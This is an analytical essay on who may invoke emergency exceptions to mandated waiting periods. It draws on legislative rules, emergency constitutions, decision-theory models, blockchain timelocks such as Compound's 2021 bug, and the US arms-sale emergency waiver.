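# Who may invoke an emergency exception to a mandated delay

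## Mandated delays, emergencies and the question of who decides

A mandated delay is a required wait between announcing an action and carrying it out. Legislatures impose such delays on their own bills, statutes impose them on governments, and programmers build them into software that controls money. The delayed actor is the person, body or system that has to wait. Nearly every such rule has an emergency exception, which allows a shorter wait, or none, when waiting would cause serious harm. Someone must decide whether an emergency exists, and if the delayed actor can do so alone and without consequence, the rule hardly constrains it.

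### What the wait is for

The US House of Representatives must make the text of most bills available to members for 72 hours before considering them. US law requires the president to notify Congress of a large foreign arms sale, usually 30 days before concluding it, so that Congress has time to block it. On many blockchains, software called a timelock holds an approved change for a fixed time before it can run, so that users can inspect the change and withdraw their funds if they dislike it.

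A mandated delay gives notice to people who would otherwise learn of the action too late. Anyone with a veto has time to use it, and others can still protest, sue or leave. The delayed actor may also reconsider. Posner and Gersen (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that timing rules on legislation serve, and should serve, to reduce agency problems, in which representatives pursue their own interests and neglect the people they act for. They argue that timing rules also serve a separate purpose, correcting "deliberative pathologies", most obviously haste.

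Whether an actor should be able to waive its own delay depends on what the delay is meant to prevent. If it is meant to keep the actor from abusing its position, letting that actor waive it defeats the purpose. If it is meant to prevent haste, self-waiver seems more reasonable, since a careful actor could reserve it for urgent cases. But people in a hurry tend to think their business is urgent, so the actors who most need the delay are also the most likely to waive it.

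### Why the exception exists and how it grows

A fixed wait applies equally to routine changes and emergencies. Three days of reflection on a tax bill does little harm, but waiting three days to repair a software flaw that thieves are already exploiting may let them take everything in the system. A delay with no exceptions also tempts people to break it openly when the stakes are high, which weakens the rule.

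Drafters can keep the exception narrow by listing the urgent subjects in advance, as the House does in part. *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives* (Rybicki, 2021) reports that the 72-hour rule does not apply to a measure declaring war or a national emergency. But a list covers only what its drafters foresaw, so the House also keeps general waivers. It can set the wait aside by unanimous consent or a two-thirds vote, and a simple majority can do so in two steps. Members first adopt a special rule (a resolution fixing the terms of debate) that lifts the one-day wait for later special rules. They then adopt another that waives the 72 hours for the bill itself.

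None of those waivers requires anyone to claim an emergency, and the House can shorten some waits without a waiver in the ordinary sense. A special rule must normally wait one "legislative day", which ends whenever the House adjourns. Rybicki describes how, on June 23, 2016, the Rules Committee presented a special rule at 1:23 a.m. and the House adjourned at 1:34. The House met again at 2:30 and took up the rule at 2:33, 70 minutes after it was presented. Opponents of such shortcuts sometimes call them "martial law" rules. Supporters of the waivers adopted near the end of a session reply that the standing rules already relax several of these waits in a session's last days, and that the relaxation rarely takes effect only because Congress now sets its adjournment date so late.

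New York's constitution comes closer to a true emergency exception, and its history shows how the use of such an exception can spread. Since 1894 the state has required a bill to be on legislators' desks in final form for three days before passage, unless the governor certifies facts that "in his or her opinion necessitate an immediate vote". *It Ain't Necessarily So* (Galie and Bopst, 2013) reports that 2,488 of the 24,437 laws enacted from 1975 through 2004, about one in ten, went through at least one house on such a "message of necessity". One of these laws named the multipurpose room at a veterans' home in Batavia, and another created a fund for tattoo and body-piercing permits. Many messages gave no facts beyond a description of the bill, and the courts have declined to examine whether the messages were proper.

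At one in ten, most bills still go through the delay, and Galie and Bopst note that use of the procedure fell in the decade before they wrote. But the count understates the problem, because the delay matters most when a bill is contested. Between 2011 and 2013, New York used messages of necessity to pass same-sex marriage, a property tax cap, a new pension tier for government employees and a major gun-control act. Andrew Cuomo, the governor at the time, said of the trade-off, "I get 100 percent for transparency. I get zero for results."

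New York's three-day rule delays the legislature, while the governor formally controls the exception. This separation did not help much, since a governor who wants a bill passed gains from the same haste as the legislators who sponsor it. The exception also requires neither an emergency nor a vote to accept the governor's message. For certain special laws on local government, the same constitution requires the governor to state facts that amount to an emergency and two-thirds of each house to agree. Galie and Bopst trace the abuse of the three-day rule to the lack of comparably strict standards.

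### Four questions about any emergency exception

Scholars have studied this problem most closely in constitutional states of emergency. These go much further than skipping a waiting period, since they usually suspend some individual rights and shift power to the executive. But the two are structured in much the same way, and there are enough states of emergency to study statistically. Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, report that about 90 percent of constitutions now contain emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

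They hold that every such provision must address, at least implicitly, six matters: the conditions for an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who monitors the legality of the government's actions, who exercises the powers, and what those powers are. For waiting periods, four questions matter most.

Written conditions for declaring an emergency do not settle who decides whether they are met. The conditions have also loosened. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, the average emergency constitution named about one ground for declaring an emergency in 1950 and about 1.7 by 2011. The share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state make the declaration rose from 59 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2017.

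Either the body that declared the emergency or a different one may use the power. What that body may do matters as much as which body it is. Some exceptions let the delayed actor complete the whole action at once. Others allow only a holding action, a limited and reversible step that stops harm from growing while other parties decide. A blockchain protocol has this limited kind of exception if it can freeze transfers for a few days but cannot move anyone's money.

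An emergency exception may end on a fixed date, when the danger passes, or whenever its holder chooses. About 36 percent of constitutions in 2017 set a time limit and required legislative approval for any extension, up from just under 19 percent in 1979. But skipping a mandated delay is often a single act, such as signing a contract or shipping a weapon, and an expiry date has no effect on an act that is already complete.

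A legislature or a court may later review the emergency declaration, the measures taken under it, or both. The reviewing body may be able to undo the action, punish someone, or only publish a finding.

The main designs for an emergency exception differ in who decides and when. Under self-certification, the delayed actor declares that an emergency exists. With an independent trigger, the exception opens only when an outside body declares an emergency or a measured condition is met, such as a price crossing a threshold. Ratification lets the delayed actor begin at once, but the action must stop or be undone unless a second body approves it. A sunset ends emergency authority on a set date unless someone renews it. After-the-fact review assesses whether the actor used the exception properly, with or without penalties.

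| Design | Who declares? | Who uses the power? | How long does it last? | Who judges it later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-certification | The delayed actor | The delayed actor | Until the delayed actor stops | No one in particular |
| Independent trigger | Another body or a measured condition | Usually the delayed actor | Often until the other body or the measurement closes it | Often no one, since the check comes first |
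| Ratification | The delayed actor | The delayed actor | Until a short deadline, longer only with approval | A second body, soon after the start |
| Sunset | Often the delayed actor | The delayed actor | Until a fixed date, unless renewed | Whoever votes on renewal |
| After-the-fact review | The delayed actor | The delayed actor | No limit of its own | A court, auditor or commission |

A single constitution may let a president declare an emergency, require parliament to approve it within days, and end it after a few months regardless. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share requiring someone other than the declarer to approve the declaration rose from 44 percent in 1950 to 56 percent in 2017, even as many countries moved the power to declare to a single person.

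### Appointing oneself and being appointed

In 2004 the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino published the standard typology of emergency powers, which has two models. In the constitutional model, which they also call neo-Roman, the constitution provides for a special regime in which the executive gains powers it normally lacks once someone declares an emergency. In the legislative model, the legislature passes ordinary statutes that delegate extra powers for the occasion, and it remains in charge of them. In Bjørnskov and Voigt's summary, the legislature should monitor the executive, investigate abuses, extend the powers if necessary and perhaps suspend them when the danger ends.

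Emergency exceptions to waiting periods mostly belong to the legislative model, because a statute creates both the delay and the exception. The model's weak point is its assumption that the legislature will keep watching after it has delegated. Galie and Bopst's tattoo fund example gives a small reason to doubt this, because legislators voted to skip a wait meant to protect their own deliberation.

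Constitutional theorists also draw an older distinction between auto-investiture, in which the holder of emergency power appoints itself, and hetero-investiture, in which someone else makes the appointment. The Roman dictator, whom a consul named for a limited term, is the classic case of hetero-investiture. Under Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958, by contrast, the president must consult other office-holders but personally decides whether a crisis exists and wields the powers. Neither of Ferejohn and Pasquino's models determines which form applies, since a constitution can require parliament to declare the emergency, and an ordinary statute can let a president certify the president's own emergency, as the arms-sale law does.

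Eighty-one percent of emergency constitutions let the head of state declare an emergency, but not all of these give the head of state the resulting powers. In a country with a ceremonial president, the cabinet may exercise them. Telling the two arrangements apart requires knowing both who declares the emergency and who uses the powers.

### Schmitt's challenge and the legalist reply

All of this assumes that rules can govern an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later served the Nazi regime, denied this. In *Political Theology* (1922) he wrote, as translated in Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt (1888–1985)*, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception".

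According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt argued that legal rules work only in roughly normal conditions. In chaos, courts and officials who keep applying them produce haphazard results and get in the way of restoring order. Every state therefore needs someone entitled to judge that conditions are no longer normal and to suspend the law. Nobody can foresee future emergencies or what they will require, so the law can at best name who decides, but it cannot guide the decision. Schmitt thought even the naming was unnecessary, and that the sovereign is whoever can in fact suspend the law and make the suspension hold. If no rule constrains the decision, whoever has the power to declare an exception also has the power to define what counts as one.

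Under self-certification, the actor subject to the delay declares its own emergencies. If no one can contradict it, that actor also decides what counts as an emergency.

Legalists reply that law can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limits on the means of dealing with it. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* (2008) contrasts them with extralegalists, who hold that a serious crisis of state calls for responses outside the law. Schmitt's premise about foresight is central to this dispute. It is a strong objection to any attempt to list every emergency in advance, as the House's short list of exempt subjects illustrates, but a much weaker one to settling the other three questions by law. Drafters can provide that one body declares and another acts, that the power lapses after thirty days, or that a court will examine the record, all without predicting the next crisis. Schmitt himself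 concedes that the law can name who decides, and if it can do that, it can also name several bodies with different jobs.

Schmitt's fallback claim, that the real sovereign is whoever can in fact override the written rules, is harder to answer on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in many contemporary western democracies nobody could successfully suspend the law altogether, and that it would be implausible to say they have no legal order. Similarly, nobody can decide on an exception to a timelock with no bypass, because the software does not provide one.

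*The Bound Executive* (2021) argues from countries' responses to the 2020 pandemic that governments remained more constrained than in the Schmittian picture, where the executive faces few legal limits in a crisis. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 declarations and identifies 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. That is a lot of law-breaking, but it falls well short of supporting Schmitt's claim that no rule can govern the decision, since a declaration can be unlawful only if a rule governs it. The figure doesn't show whether the lawful declarations were wise.

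### Two ways to be wrong

Judging whether a decision about the exception was wise requires separate terms. A false emergency occurs when someone uses the exception but waiting would have been better, and a missed emergency occurs when the delay stays in force but skipping it would have been better. Neither term implies bad faith. An honest official can panic, and a cynical one can invoke the exception for selfish reasons when it happens to be needed.

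With the same information, a stricter test for invoking the exception produces fewer false emergencies but more missed ones. The designs in the table also differ in what the decider knows. The delayed actor is often closest to the facts but has the most to gain from reading them generously, while an outside body may be impartial but decide too late. Moving the decision from one to the other can therefore change both kinds of error, by amounts that depend on how likely and how harmful each error is.

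Missing a real emergency is a more visible error than declaring a false one. When a missed emergency ends in disaster, everyone can see the damage and ask who insisted on waiting. After a false emergency, an objection that someone would have raised during the delay never gets made, and the actor can say that nothing went wrong because of the quick action.

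## Weighing false emergencies against missed ones

How sure someone should be before skipping a mandated delay depends on how much damage each mistake does. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real. Let L be the loss from waiting if it is real, and H the harm from skipping the delay if it is not. Waiting does damage only when the emergency is real, so on average it costs pL. Skipping does damage only when the emergency is false, so on average it costs (1 − p)H. Skipping is the better choice when (1 − p)H is smaller than pL, which rearranges to:

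p > H / (H + L)

Suppose H, the harm from skipping the delay when there is no emergency, is 900 units, and L, the harm from waiting during a real one, is 100. The threshold is then 900/1,000, or 0.9. Someone who is 80 percent sure of the emergency should still wait, because the expected harm is 80 from waiting and 180 from skipping the delay. If H is 100 and L is 900, the threshold falls to 0.1 and a mild suspicion is enough. A rule that allows the exception whenever an emergency is "probable" therefore sets the bar too low in the first case and too high in the second.

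The formula assumes that skipping the delay avoids the whole loss, L, but often some of the damage happens before anyone can act. If skipping the delay would avoid only half of L, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

### What the delayed actor will do

H falls mostly on other people, such as those who would have objected or left during the wait, so the delayed actor has reason to ignore it. Assume the actor bears all of L and none of H. It also gains B from skipping the delay, whether or not the emergency is real, because it gets its way sooner and with less opposition. If the claim is false, the actor expects a penalty K, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

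Skipping is then worth B − (1 − p)K to the actor, and waiting is worth −pL. It skips when:

p > (K − B) / (K + L)

With L at 100 and B at 10, the penalty moves the actor's threshold as follows.

| Expected penalty K | Actor skips when p exceeds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | a number below zero | It always skips |
| 90 | 0.42 | It skips on less than even odds |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | It skips exactly when it should |
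| 5,000 | 0.98 | It waits through some real emergencies |

With no penalty, the actor skips the delay even when it knows the emergency is false, gaining 10 (B) while others lose 900. A penalty (K) of 900, equal to the harm, would be too low because the actor gains 10 every time it skips but incurs the penalty only when the claim is false. At the right threshold, one claim in ten is false, so cancelling the gain of 10 takes an extra 100, which makes the correct penalty 1,000.

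A penalty of 5,000 leads to missed emergencies. An actor that is 95 percent sure there is an emergency will still wait, even though the average loss is 95 from waiting and 45 from skipping the delay.

A rough estimate of K is good enough in this example, since halving it to 500 lowers the threshold to 0.82 and doubling it to 2,000 raises the threshold to 0.95. Who bears L matters more. If the actor feels only a tenth of the loss from waiting, a penalty of 1,000 raises its threshold to 0.98. Doctors who face prison for intervening too early, and little for intervening too late, are in roughly this position. If reviewers catch one false claim in five, the sanction has to be 5,000 to produce an expected penalty of 1,000.

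### The price of asking someone else

A rule can also take the decision away from the actor and give it to a second decider with no stake in the outcome. If the second decider needs t hours to decide, the full delay is T hours, and the loss accrues evenly over the delay, the expected loss from asking is pLt/T.

Suppose the probability p that an emergency is real is 0.9. Waiting out the full delay in a real emergency does 100 units of harm (L), which builds evenly over the delay, and skipping the delay in a false emergency does 900 (H). Deciding without asking a second person then leads to an average of 90 units of harm, whether the decision is to act or to wait. If the second decider is always right, the only harm from asking is what builds up in a real emergency before the answer arrives. With a seven-day delay (T) and a two-hour answer (t), that averages about 1 unit, and acting without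 asking is better only when p exceeds H/(H + Lt/T), or about 0.999. With a one-day delay and a twelve-hour answer, the expected harm from asking rises to 45 units and the threshold falls to about 0.95.

Losses rarely accrue evenly, though, so the calculation should use the share of the loss that has already happened when the answer comes, instead of t/T. If a theft finishes in ten minutes, the loss is the same after a two-hour consultation as after waiting the full week.

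Blockchain thefts give some idea of how long it takes to get approval for an emergency intervention. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 52 emergency interventions with verified timing. Where a small set of keyholders could act directly, the median time to contain the incident was about 30 minutes. Councils with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes of all token holders took days to weeks. These figures don't isolate the effect of who decides, since the votes mostly concerned recovering funds that someone else had already frozen. But when losses build over days, waiting an extra hour for a council usually adds little to them.

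Keyholders cannot act fast enough to stop a flash loan attack, in which a thief borrows and repays a huge sum inside a single transaction. Only a condition that the software checks automatically can help. By contrast, it took six days for anyone to detect the theft of about $625 million from the Ronin Bridge in March 2022, so an hour's consultation would have added almost nothing to the loss.

### Escape clauses in economics

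Economists have studied the same trade-off in rules that limit spending. A company lets a division manager spend up to a limit but requires documents for anything above it. A government accepts a ceiling on its deficit but may exceed it after a natural disaster. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, asked when a cap with this kind of escape clause is the best rule available.

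Their model has a principal, who sets the rule, and an agent, who spends the money. Only the agent knows how valuable spending currently is, and the agent always wants to spend somewhat more than the principal would choose. Neither can pay the other to behave differently, but the principal can pay for an audit that reveals the agent's true need. She commits in advance to what the agent may spend with and without an audit.

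If audits are cheap enough, and worth using at all, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The agent spends as it likes up to the cap and must request an audit to spend more. If the audit finds that its need is above a set threshold, it receives the amount the principal would have chosen; otherwise, she punishes it. Audits also restrain agents who never request one, because an agent with modest needs can no longer pretend to have large ones.

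The best rule still leaves some emergencies unmet. An agent whose need is just below the threshold for an audit stays at the cap, although the principal would let it spend more if she knew its need. She accepts this because the audit would cost more than the extra spending is worth. For a similar reason, Halac and Yared prove that auditing every agent is never optimal, however cheap audits are. The principal does better by offering a low amount without an audit, which agents with the least need will take.

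When audits are more expensive, the best rule can be for the principal to audit middling claims and let the largest through unchecked. This saves money on audits, but it requires her to honor allowances she knows to be wasteful. If she can't commit to that, the cap with an escape clause is again the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile. The published version, *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020), has the same pattern of results.

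Halac and Yared's model applies to mandated delays if speed takes the place of spending. The delayed actor wants to move faster than others would like, the delay caps its speed, and the escape clause requires a check by someone else. On this reading, the result favors an independent trigger where checking takes few resources. It counts against self-certification, because without audits the best rule under the model's assumptions is a cap with no escape clause.

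Several assumptions limit how widely this applies. Audits in the model are always right. Halac and Yared conjecture that their results survive if audits are fairly accurate, while very inaccurate ones amount to burning money. Their principal can also punish a false request as severely as she likes. They leave out random audits partly because she could then audit almost nobody and still deter everyone. This is the logic of K, in which a small chance of a huge sanction deters as much as a certain moderate one.

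The model's most important gap for mandated delays is that nothing in it takes time. It assumes every audit costs the same. But when the cost of asking is pLt/T, it rises with L, so the most urgent cases cost the most to check. Halac and Yared suggest that their analysis extends to audit costs that rise with need, provided they don't rise too quickly. An emergency that is over in minutes may well violate that condition.

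### Having no exception at all

Under a rule with no exception, every real emergency results in a loss of L, and false emergencies result in no loss. Whether this is a good rule depends mostly on how many of the claims would have been real.

Suppose that one claim in twenty is real, with H and L as before. Waiting out the delay every time does an average harm of 5 per claim, and skipping it every time does 855. If a second decider rules on each claim within two hours of the start of a seven-day delay, and is right 95 percent of the time for real and false claims alike, the average harm is about 43, nearly all of it from the few false claims approved by mistake. Allowing no exception therefore does less harm than relying on this decider, unless more than about a third of the claims are real. A strict procedure should raise that share by discouraging weak claims, so the comparison is unfair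 to a well-designed exception. But a drafter who expects mostly false claims has a sound reason to allow no exception.

An exception can also do harm while nobody is using it. Elem and Talmon's model of the expected cost of an emergency power includes a standing cost, the trust that users lose because someone holds the power at all. For each kind of incident, the model then adds the incident's probability multiplied by the sum of the damage done before containment and the disruption from intervening. They concede that nobody can measure the standing cost with much confidence, but it is real because whoever holds an emergency key can misuse it, lose it to a thief or be forced to hand it over.

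Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has estimated this risk for rollups, which are networks that process transactions outside Ethereum's main chain and rely on software called a proof system to check the results. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) compares a rollup whose security council can overrule the software with one whose council cannot. Buterin assumes that each of eight council members has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, and that overruling the software takes six votes. Under these assumptions, there is about a 0.002 percent chance that six or more members fail together and can force a wrong result. There is about a 3.8 percent chance that three or more fail, which leaves too few to correct the software if it breaks.

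On those figures, the council's power makes the rollup safer unless the software's chance of failure is below about 1 in 41,000. That result depends heavily on the assumption that members fail independently, and Buterin warns that they could collude or fall to the same hack. If a single event has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of compromising the whole council, the break-even point rises to roughly 1 in 1,000, and removing the override makes sense for software that is good but far from perfect.

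People can still break a legal rule that has no exception. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2019) found that, under a condition on how shocks are distributed, the best deficit limit triggers the largest available penalty whenever a government breaks it. It is best for governments to break the limit in extreme circumstances only if the available penalties are weak and such circumstances are rare. A known penalty for breaking a strict rule therefore serves as a crude exception, which a timelock with no bypass does not offer.

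### The Compound bug of 2021

Compound is a lending protocol on Ethereum. Users deposit crypto assets to earn interest and borrow against their deposits, and some also earn rewards in a token called COMP. COMP holders vote on changes to the code. Any change took at least seven days to go through review, voting and a timelock. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, this process was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to move the founding company out of its central role in decisions.

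Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* (2021) dates Proposal 62, which changed how Compound paid rewards, to September 21, 2021. Voters approved it by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on September 29 with a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Nobody caught the bug during the wait, though everyone had a week to inspect the code.

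Within hours, a community member submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched the rewards off until someone wrote a proper fix. Even this temporary measure had to wait the same seven days. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, wrote that there were "no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution", as quoted in NewsBTC's *Compound Finance Suffers Bug*.

At first the loss seemed to be capped at about 280,000 COMP, the amount in the contract that paid the rewards. On October 3, someone triggered a function that moved more tokens into that contract from a reserve, 202,472.5 COMP according to BNN Bloomberg's *DeFi platform's mistaken token giveaway climbs to $160 million*. Security researchers had known about the function for days. A developer called Banteg told Decrypt (*$160M At Risk Due to Bug in DeFi Lending Protocol Compound*, 2021) that the researchers had kept quiet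 because there was no fix, and had hoped nobody would notice.

Voters approved Proposal 63 by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author canceled it on October 6, before it took effect, because it would have broken other applications that claimed rewards automatically. Tally, a newsletter on protocol governance, reported that some voters had opposed it for the same reason. Proposal 64, which fixed the bug without breaking those applications, took effect on October 8, nine days after the faulty upgrade. So the delay did some good even here, because it gave people time to replace the first fix with a better one.

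Compound (2021) gave the final accounting in its October 14 newsletter. Users had returned 163,000 COMP, another 130,000 had never left the contract, and about 200,000 were still missing. At the October 4 price of $316, the missing tokens were worth about $63 million, close to Tally's estimate of $60 million. Headlines gave much larger figures because they counted everything that had been at risk.

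Only part of that loss came from the wait. No human procedure would have been fast enough to stop the claims made in the first hours. But a pause at any time in the first four days would have kept another 202,472.5 COMP, worth about $64 million, out of the faulty contract. In the model's terms, this was a second lump of loss, which even a decider who needed a whole day could have prevented.

But the delay also protected Compound's deposits, which the bug never touched. They totaled $18.5 billion in October 2021, about 290 times the value of the tokens that a pause would have saved. A key that could push any change through without waiting would have given whoever held or stole it access to those deposits. If such a key carried more than about a 1 in 290 chance of losing them all, the expected loss would have exceeded what the key saved in 2021, and few people would trust a handful of keyholders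 to be safer than that.

The comparison is very different for a narrower power. A key that could only suspend reward payments could not have moved anyone's deposits. Its holder could at most have interrupted the rewards and the applications that relied on them. H is small for such a key, so a modest probability of a real emergency justifies using it. Tally also raised the idea of a fast track, where proposals would face a much shorter delay but need a higher share of the vote. Proposal 63 got about 87 percent of the votes cast, enough to clear a two-thirds bar.

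Supporters of a rule without exceptions can reply that it makes people more careful, since they know they can't quickly correct a mistake. Compound's community did discuss stricter testing after the bug. Yet in August 2022 another faulty upgrade, which had passed three audits, froze the protocol's $800 million market in ether, Ethereum's currency. The Defiant's *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug* reported that withdrawals would stay frozen for about a week while the fix went through governance. A timelock is supposed to give users time to withdraw their money, but in this case the wait kept them from doing so.

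The fix in 2022 was to undo the upgrade. After the 2021 bug, a community member had proposed a mechanism that would let the community roll back a flawed proposal. Such an exception is hard to abuse because it can only restore code that was already running, although its holder could still bring back a flaw that an upgrade had repaired.

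## The delayed actor certifies its own emergency

Compound's rules gave nobody an emergency exception. Under US arms sales law, by contrast, the president must wait before concluding a large sale but can end the wait by declaring an emergency, without anyone else's agreement. In practice, the Secretary of State notifies Congress and declares the emergency on the president's behalf.

Federal agencies do something similar when they skip public comment on a new rule for "good cause," as does a president who declares a national emergency. But the arms-sale exception has been in the law since 1974 and is unusually well documented, including by an official investigation of its most disputed use.

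### The wait before an arms sale

The Arms Export Control Act covers two kinds of sale. In a foreign military sale, the US government buys the weapons and sells them to another government. In a direct commercial sale, the foreign government deals with an American company, which needs an export license. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), the president must formally notify Congress 30 calendar days before making the official offer in a government sale or issuing the license in a commercial one. For NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the wait is 15 days. Days when Congress is in recess count toward the wait.

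Sales to the 30-day countries require notice from $14 million for major defense equipment and $50 million for other defense goods and services. For the 15-day group, the thresholds are $25 million and $100 million.

Congress also gets an earlier warning that the law does not require. A Defense Department official promised it in a letter in 1976. Since 2012 the State Department has shown proposed sales to the foreign affairs committees of both houses 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. A committee member with serious concerns can place a "hold", and the department then generally doesn't send the notice. Holds have no legal force, but as long as the department respects them, one senior member can stall a sale for more than a year.

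### Why Congress needs two-thirds of both houses

To forbid a sale, Congress has to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which goes to the president for signature. The president proposed the sale and will normally veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A sale therefore survives if slightly more than a third of either house sides with the president.

Congress originally had an easier way to block a sale, a concurrent resolution, which needs only a majority in each house and never goes to the president. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress then switched to joint resolutions but has never blocked a sale with one. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2025) treats the ruling as the start of a long decline in congressional control over arms exports.

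Despite that record, the wait can matter, as a 1986 sale to Saudi Arabia shows. On April 8 President Reagan formally proposed to sell the Saudis a package of missiles that included portable Stinger anti-aircraft weapons. The Senate voted against the sale 73 to 22 on May 6, and the House 356 to 62 on May 7, the 29th day of the 30-day wait. Reagan vetoed the resolution, but on the same day he dropped the Stingers from the package. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding him. Congress still got the most controversial weapon removed because it had time to build a majority before the sale went through.

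### What the president has to declare

The president can skip the wait by stating in the formal notice that "an emergency exists" and that U.S. national security interests require the sale immediately. The notice must include a "detailed justification" that describes the emergency and discusses the interests at stake.

The Act does not define an emergency, limit the value of the sales, or require that the weapons be ready to ship. *U.S. Arms Sales to the Middle East* (Sharp, Blanchard and Thomas, 2019) traces the requirement for a detailed justification to 1979, when Congress amended the law after President Carter used the waiver to arm North Yemen.

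The waiver may not cover every sale to which presidents have applied it. The Congressional Research Service's *Waiver of Congressional Notification Period in the Arms Export Control Act* (2019) traces the problem to 2000, when Congress inserted a paragraph about commercial satellites into the section on commercial sales. This moved the 30-day rule from subparagraph (B) to (C), but the sentence on waivers still mentions only (A) and (B). Read literally, the waiver may no longer cover commercial sales to 30-day countries. Congress may have made a mistake, though courts do not usually assume so. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo nonetheless used the waiver in 2019 for commercial exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A delayed actor that can invoke the exception alone is also the first to decide what it covers.

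Congress has written a tighter waiver elsewhere. Under the Foreign Assistance Act, the president can override arms-sale restrictions for up to $750 million of cash sales a year, with a limit of $500 million for any one country. The president still makes the required finding that the sale is "vital" to US security, but must consult four congressional committees and give them a written justification before using the waiver.

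### From three uses to ten

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State’s Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) counts three times that presidents used the emergency waiver in the Arms Export Control Act before 2019. Carter invoked it in 1979, during fighting between North and South Yemen. Reagan invoked it in 1984 to send Stinger missiles to Saudi Arabia during the Iran-Iraq War. George H. W. Bush invoked it in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

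The 1984 case was the most awkward of these. Sharp and colleagues recount that Reagan withdrew a proposal to sell Stingers to the Saudis that March after opposition in Congress. He declared the emergency in May, when attacks on Gulf shipping were escalating. The danger had grown, but the waiver also let him make a sale that Congress had just resisted.

Since 2019 the waiver has become much more common.

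| Date | Recipients | What the waiver covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 24, 2019 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Jordan | 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion |
| April 24, 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 8, 2023 | Israel | Tank shells |
| December 29, 2023 | Israel | Artillery shells, fuzes and charges |
| April 29, 2024 | Ukraine | Support for HAWK air defense missiles |
| May 10, 2024 | Ukraine | Three HIMARS rocket launchers |
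| February 28, 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers |
| March 6, 2026 | Israel | Bombs |
| March 19, 2026 | UAE, Kuwait, Jordan | Radars, missiles, air defense and aircraft support |
| May 1, 2026 | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait, UAE | Air defense systems and guided rockets worth $8.6 billion |

Administrations of both parties have thus issued emergency declarations on at least ten dates in seven years, compared with three in the previous 45. In December 2023, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) still described such declarations as rare. Six more followed in the next 28 months.

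Frequent use of the emergency exception doesn't prove abuse. Ukraine and Israel were at war when they received these weapons, and some of the sales were small. The two Israeli waivers of December 2023 covered just over $250 million, in a fiscal year when US foreign military sales totaled $117.9 billion. Even so, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, questioned the need for them. Israel's wait was only 15 days, and the administration had not published its detailed justification.

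The waivers of spring 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, were far larger. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put the March 19 package at more than $20 billion. In a statement from his office, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls out Trump Admin* (2026), he said that only one of the package's dozen cases contained equipment ready for immediate export. Meeks is a political opponent of the administration, but delivery records could confirm or refute this claim.

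The May 1 package came more than three weeks into a ceasefire, according to Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026). A ceasefire can be a sensible time to restock, and Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States* (2026) described this one as increasingly fragile. But the public had little information with which to judge the decision. Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) reported that the announcements for all four countries used much the same wording and that the State Department did not answer questions about its reasons.

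The waiver also weakens Congress when nobody is using it. In September 2026 Meeks placed a hold on a $2.8 billion sale to Israel that included 40,000 bombs of 2,000 pounds each. Lee (2026) reported in *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* that the hold would probably not affect the sale, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio could declare an emergency once Congress had formal notice. Holds used to work because the department chose to respect them, but they carry less weight now that everyone knows the department has a quick way around them.

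### The 2019 certification

In late March 2019, congressional holds were blocking 16 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which led a coalition fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The United Nations attributed 10,852 civilian casualties to the coalition's airstrikes between March 2015 and November 2018. Members of Congress cited those casualties, and later the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents. State Department officials told the department's Office of Inspector General that they believed congressional review was hindering arms exports, which the president's security strategy sought to increase.

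The department began considering an emergency declaration in early April, and that month its staff first cited Iranian threats as the basis for one. On May 4 Pompeo gave his staff instructions that the department later blacked out of the public report. He briefed Congress on the Iranian threat on May 21, approved the certification after working hours on May 23 and announced it the next day.

The certification covered 22 transfers. Congress had already placed holds on 15 of them, six for more than a year, and the held cases included at least $3.8 billion in precision-guided munitions and related items.

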